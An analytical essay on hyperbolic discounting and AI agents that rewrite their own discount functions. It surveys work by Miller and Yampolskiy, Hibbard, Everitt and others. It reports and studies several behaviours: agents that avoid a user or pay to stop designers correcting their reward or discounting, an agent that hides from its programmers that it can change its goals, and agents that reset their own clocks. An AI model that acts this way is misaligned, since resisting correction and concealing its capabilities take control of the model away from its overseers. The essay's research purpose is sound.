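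Rewriting its discounting is worth more to an agent that will face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the agent will get the same offer every week for a year, and would otherwise take the 16 each time. By Monday's weights, waiting adds 2 in the first week, 1.2 in the second, 0.8 in the third, and about 9.6 in total over the 52 weeks. A commitment device that binds the agent only this Tuesday is still worth 2.

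This seems to conflict with Stephen Omohundro's well-known 2008 argument that AI systems will try to preserve their utility functions (the scales by which they value outcomes), because an agent with new goals would usually do less for the old ones. But Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent open to blackmail, which might gain by visibly acquiring a dislike of giving in. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception to an agent's own later selves, whose behaviour a rewrite could also improve. A hyperbolic agent that leaves its program alone does not preserve its present priorities, because the same code will rank Tuesday and Wednesday differently tomorrow.

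### What the agent would become

A hyperbolic agent would not switch to exponential discounting, because no exponential function matches its current weights. Suppose that on Monday it gives rewards on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/3. An exponential function that starts at 1 and has a weight of 1/2 on Tuesday has a weight of 1/4 on Wednesday, and one with a weight of 1/3 on Wednesday has a weight of about 0.58 on Tuesday.

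With γ = 2/3, the agent would weigh Tuesday against Wednesday as Monday's agent does, and it would wait for the 30. But it would make some other choices differently. Monday's agent prefers 10 on Thursday to 7 on Wednesday, valuing them at 2.5 and 2.33. An agent with γ = 2/3 would take the 7, because on Wednesday it would value the 10 at only 6.67.

The best rewrite keeps Monday's weights and attaches them to the calendar. No outcome the agent can secure is worth more on Monday than its best plan, and by Lattimore and Hutter's test, a later self whose weights are proportional to Monday's will carry that plan out. Miller and Yampolskiy propose replacing 1/(1+t) with

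1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the time since the rewrite. This is the anchored hyperbola, with the day of the rewrite as its anchor.

The agent's later choices depend on when it freezes its weights.

| Day of the rewrite | Weight on Tuesday | Weight on Wednesday | Value of 16 | Value of 30 | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5.33 | 7.5 | 30 |
| Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
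| Tuesday | 1 | 1/2 | 16 | 15 | 16 |

An agent that waits until Tuesday to freeze its weights takes the 16 this week. If the same offer returns next week, it waits for the 30, because its frozen weights are 1/8 for the day of the 16 and 1/9 for the day of the 30. Its choices are consistent from Tuesday onwards, but on Monday it preferred to wait for the 30 this week too.

Miller and Yampolskiy count m from the rewrite in their formula, but elsewhere they refer to the time since the agent's creation. The difference is large for a year-old agent. Counting from its creation would immediately make it almost perfectly patient, so it would wait a day for 11 instead of taking 10 now. Under its present weights, it prefers the 10, so it has reason to count from the rewrite.

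An agent that fixes its hyperbolic discount curve to one date grows more patient as time passes. If on Monday it hardly distinguishes day 100 from day 101, it will still hardly distinguish them when day 100 arrives. abramdemski (2012) describes the same outcome in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, where a hyperbolic agent that could modify itself perfectly would fix its curve to one point in time, and its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life.

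This may change the agent's behaviour only slightly. Suppose an agent has 100 units to use up over four days, and its satisfaction each day is the logarithm of what it uses.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1/(1+t) reapplied every day | 48 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 7.9 |
| Weights frozen on day 1 | 48 | 24 | 16 | 12 |

With logarithms, the first row is the same whether or not the agent foresees its own replanning. The rewrite takes nothing from the first self on day 1 and mainly moves about four units from day 2 to day 4. Under the first day's weights, this improvement is worth about 1.3% of the stock, so the agent would not rewrite itself if doing so used up more than that.

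### Accepting the later preferences instead

An agent could also become consistent by adopting the steep discounting it expects of its later selves. abramdemski suggests that people sometimes do this. Knowing that they will discount steeply in the future, they accept a steep rate now and "live in the present".

If the 1/(1+t) agent did this with daily steps, it would discount exponentially, with γ = 1/2. On Tuesday, it will value a reward on Wednesday half as much as one on Tuesday. If it accepts that rate on Monday, when Tuesday's weight is 1/2, it must give Wednesday a weight of 1/4 and, by the same reasoning, Thursday 1/8. With these weights, the agent plans on Monday to take the 16, and does so.

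The resulting rate depends on how often the agent chooses. With hourly steps, each self discounts the next hour by a factor of 24/25, which compounds to about 0.38 a day instead of 0.5.

Giving way is worth 8 and freezing is worth 10 by Monday's weights, so an agent that judges by its present weights will freeze. Miller and Yampolskiy treat this as true by definition. They argue that if the agent were content for its later self to make different trade-offs, the weights it started with would not really have been its own. In a comment on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2017), Vanessa Kosoy similarly argues that an agent designing a new agent should give it the designer's current utility function.

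We can work out from the definition what an agent would do if it cared only about Monday's weighted sum. But an agent that makes hyperbolic choices may care about other things too. For example, a person who wants to save may also want her later self to be free to change her mind, and a discount function does not represent that wish.

Stuart_Armstrong raises a different difficulty. He models a person who has long-term and short-term rewards. She discounts both exponentially, the short-term ones much faster, and restarts both curves every turn. If she freezes her weights, the short-term rewards soon count for very little. With factors of 0.99 and 0.5, their weight relative to the long-term rewards falls to about a thousandth of its original value after ten turns. Since the short-term rewards include pleasures such as food and sex, she loses much of what she enjoys.

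Using the same factor for both kinds would avoid this, but short-term pleasures would then count for far more in her long-term plans than they do now. Stuart_Armstrong also suggests looking at how the person typically lives and designing a consistent reward function that produces about the same mix of pleasures and plans, more efficiently. This is a sensible aim for someone trying to help an inconsistent person, while Kosoy's answer fits an agent deciding for itself. The anchored hyperbola avoids the difficulty because it gives all rewards on the same date the same weight.

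### What the theorems on self-modification cover

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, considers an agent that chooses both an action and its next policy at each step. He proves that this agent will never modify itself if the discount factor γ is constant, the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and the agent switches policies only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to another policy were strictly better. Hibbard removes the present reward and the factor γ from both sides of the comparison, which shows that, after at least one possible observation, the new policy would be better than the original from the next step onwards. But the original policy always makes the best choice, so this is impossible.

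Hibbard concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its discounting. For a hyperbolic agent, the step that removes γ fails. On Monday, the agent prefers waiting on Tuesday to taking the 16, but on Tuesday it prefers taking the 16.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes it will keep its present policy even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts what its modified self would do.

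In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a command that sets its utility to the maximum in every situation. A hedonistic agent would use the command. An ignorant agent would see no difference between using it and not using it. A realistic agent would refuse because it would foresee that its modified self would no longer care about winning.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy a realistic agent adopts still acts optimally by its original utility function. Hibbard's result is weaker because he shows only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, and he relies on his tie-breaking rule. But Everitt and colleagues also assume a fixed γ that their agents cannot change. The last column of the next table applies their definitions to the hyperbolic agent, which they do not consider.

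| Agent | Judges a rewrite by | Expects its later choices to follow | Result with a fixed γ | Hyperbolic agent on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its later standard | Its present policy | Sets its utility to the maximum | Gives every date the largest weight it can |
| Ignorant | Its present standard | Its present policy | Is indifferent to modification | Sees no gain in a rewrite |
| Realistic | Its present standard | Its modified policy | Makes only harmless changes | Freezes Monday's weights |

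A time-consistent agent that foresees the effects of changing its goals, and judges them by its current preferences, will keep its goals. The same reasoning gives a hyperbolic agent a reason to change its discount function, because its later choices can otherwise conflict with its current preferences.

A designer may not want the agent to have this foresight. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studies agents that become inconsistent because their reward function changes, not because of how they discount. In one example, an agent is mistakenly rewarded for collecting rocks. If it meets the user, the user corrects the reward function to reward diamonds instead. An agent that foresees this correction avoids the user and collects rocks, but an agent that plans as if its present reward function will always control its actions has no reason to avoid the user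 and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

Similarly, a naive hyperbolic agent would have no reason to stop its designers from correcting its discount function, though until then a money pump could still exploit it. A sophisticated agent that had frozen its weights on Monday would give up as much as 2 units to stop its designers from giving it an exponential function with γ = 0.5, because with that function it would take the 16. The paper suggests that the learning method may affect which kind of agent a designer gets. Some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the policy the agent is following, may naturally take later changes into account, while Q-learning may ignore them.

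Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, ask what happens if the agent makes small mistakes. Suppose its initial policy is worth at most ε less than the best one. A loss of δ at step t reduces the value of the policy at step 1 by only γ^(t−1)δ, so the agent may adopt a modification that later costs it as much as

ε/γ^(t−1),

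up to the value of its entire future, 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit reaches that maximum of 10 by step 67. This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate this badly.

The paper also considers agents whose discount factor γ is lower than the correct one. The ability to self-modify does not increase these agents' worst-case loss, but it does not lead them to correct their discounting either. They judge every rewrite by their current γ, so they would consider becoming more patient a mistake.

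Tětek and colleagues explicitly assume exponential discounting. Their reasoning about small mistakes would also apply to an agent that had frozen the weights 1/(1+t), but the possible loss would grow more slowly. A loss 66 days away counts for 1/67 as much as a loss today, so an error of 0.01 today could permit a loss of 0.67 then, instead of 10 under exponential discounting. None of these papers proves that a hyperbolic agent would freeze its weights or contradicts the argument that it would.

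### Costs, delays and other ways to bind

Miller and Yampolskiy themselves list reasons why an agent might not rewrite its discounting, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked access to its utility function. It may also dislike being changed, which would weigh against the gain from rewriting. They compare this to a woman who wants to marry a very charitable person but is irritated that such people often put strangers before their families. If she could edit out her irritation, she might decide that doing so would change too much of herself.

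The agent may also put the rewrite off. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine a superintelligence racing to gather resources before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach, so that it would lose substantial resources by spending even a few nanoseconds on a rewrite. They also suggest that an agent planning to turn against its programmers might delay to hide that it can change its own purposes.

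Hyperbolic discounting provides a more ordinary reason to delay. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward on the day it makes the rewrite, and the choice between 16 and 30 is more than a week away. Today, losing that unit tomorrow counts only half as much as losing it now. On the Monday before the choice, the agent will make the rewrite, because it will then gain 2 and lose 1. A sophisticated agent knows this, so each earlier self leaves the rewrite to a later one, until the last day when it is still worthwhile. An agent that has misjudged the date of the choice may wait too long.

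If the agent has an easier way to bind its later self, it does not need to rewrite its discounting. It could use ordinary commitment devices or, as Miller and Yampolskiy suggest, reduce its later self's intelligence, resources or information. The later self would know what the earlier one wanted and might follow the plan because it trusted the earlier self's judgement more than its own. Miller and Yampolskiy acknowledge that this is dangerous and fails if the later self faces too many situations for the earlier one to cover with instructions in advance.

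It would also be an awkward way to secure the 30. Tuesday's self disagrees with Monday's because its weights are different, not because it has reasoned badly. If Tuesday's self understands the two offers, it has no reason to defer to Monday's, so Monday's self would have to leave it too confused to compare 16 with 15. A commitment device is better for a single choice the agent can foresee, but a rewrite also covers choices the agent has not thought of.

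### Who controls the clock

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* proves that an agent's plan may require different actions in the same state at different times. An agent with frozen weights therefore has to track how much time has passed.

The paper also defines the value of each action for resolute and naive agents. A resolute agent's values depend on the time, while a naive agent always uses the resolute agent's values at time zero. A naive agent therefore behaves like a resolute one whose clock never moves. Anyone who could reset a resolute agent's clock every morning would turn it back into a sliding hyperbolic agent and could pump it for money again.

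Whether the agent would reset the clock itself depends on how thorough the rewrite was. If Tuesday's self has Monday's weights, it wants to wait for the 30 and has no reason to interfere. But if the new formula controls only its choices and the agent still has an underlying preference for the 16, it can get the 16 by setting m back to zero. Miller and Yampolskiy consider a similar agent, only partly bound to its past self's wishes, that exploits relativity instead. Time passes more slowly for a fast traveller, or for someone close to a black hole, than for those who stay at home, so the agent could change its own elapsed time by choosing where to go.

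Copies of an agent can also come to make different choices. Suppose an agent freezes its weights and sends a copy to another solar system at close to the speed of light. When the copy returns, 99 days have passed at home but only 9 for the traveller (a real trip would take years). Each can then take 94 now or 100 tomorrow. The agent at home values the 100 at 99.0 and waits, while the traveller values it at 90.9 and takes the 94, even though each is time-consistent by its own clock.

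A program that counted only its own running time would have the same problem after a long pause. An outside calendar would fix this if the program could trust it.

### Reversals without a wish for commitment

An agent can appear to discount hyperbolically without having a discount function it would want to change. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model agents that care equally about every date but find distant rewards hard to judge. The agent forms a noisy estimate of each reward and combines it with its prior belief about rewards of that kind. It relies more on the prior belief when the estimate is noisier, as it is for distant rewards.

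Suppose the prior belief has mean zero and variance σᵤ², and the variance of the noise is σ² times the delay t. On average, the agent then values a reward of true size u at

u/(1 + αt), where α = σ²/σᵤ².

This is the hyperbolic formula, with α in place of k. If α is 1, the agent's average estimates of the 16 and the 30 match the hyperbolic agent's values on both days. More often than not, the agent would choose the 30 if it had to decide on Monday and the 16 if it could decide on Tuesday.

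An observer who knows the true rewards can predict this switch, but the agent can't. On Monday, it expects to have better estimates on Tuesday, but it doesn't know in which direction they will differ. It therefore has no reason to bind itself, and freezing Monday's valuations would make it ignore what it learned overnight. It does have reason to seek better forecasts. Gabaix and Laibson compare the agent to a driver who hits a pothole because it looked small from a distance. She needs a clearer view of the road rather than more self-control.

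Gabaix and Laibson point out that people seldom buy commitment for its own sake, apart from a few products such as website blockers, and that in experiments most people will pay little or nothing for it. This fits their model, but it fits naive hyperbolic discounting equally well. Giving people more time to think is a better test, because it should improve their forecasts without changing a true discount function. In one experiment they cite, people who had an hour to decide how to divide a task between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided immediately.

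An artificial agent's choices can follow a hyperbolic pattern because of the weights it gives to different dates or because of the quality of its forecasts. The pattern alone is therefore not enough to predict whether the agent would rewrite its own discounting, and one would also need to know the cause.

### Whether a trained network has anything to rewrite

The argument for rewriting assumes that the agent has a discount function and uses it to judge plans. This is clearly true of some programs, such as a planning program with the formula 1/(1+kt) in its code, or a multi-horizon agent that combines the values from its heads with a fixed list of weights. Changing the formula or the weights changes how the program chooses.

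In an ordinary deep reinforcement-learning agent, γ is a parameter of the training algorithm. It affects the values or actions that the network learns, but the finished network need not contain γ. Changing γ in the settings after training does not change how the network chooses actions.

The behaviour a network learns may not match the γ used in training. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tests this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1/2 but raises its next reward by 1. An agent trained with γ = 0 should ignore the next reward and defect every time.

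With a simple learning algorithm, agents almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and copies the more successful ones. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained with γ = 0. An agent that had cooperated on the previous step collected a higher reward, so it was more likely to be copied.

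Some agents cooperated even without this outer process. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. It tended to repeat its actions, so it usually cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when its reward was higher whichever action it took. It therefore overestimated the immediate value of cooperating, and an observer might have wrongly concluded that it valued future rewards.

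These experiments show that the training discount does not determine how patiently an agent behaves, but not that the agents had acquired a different discount function or could inspect and rewrite one. Miller and Yampolskiy argue that if an advanced AI's utility function emerges unpredictably, it will almost certainly be time inconsistent, because most ways of discounting are. But training does not produce discount functions at random, and a network may learn habits that no single discount function describes.

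A trained agent could still affect discounting by helping to design its successor. If it judged the successor by its own present discount weights, it would have the same reason to preserve those weights in the successor as to freeze them in itself. Setting the successor's training discount might not be enough to do this, since even training with γ = 0 did not reliably produce agents that acted only for the present.
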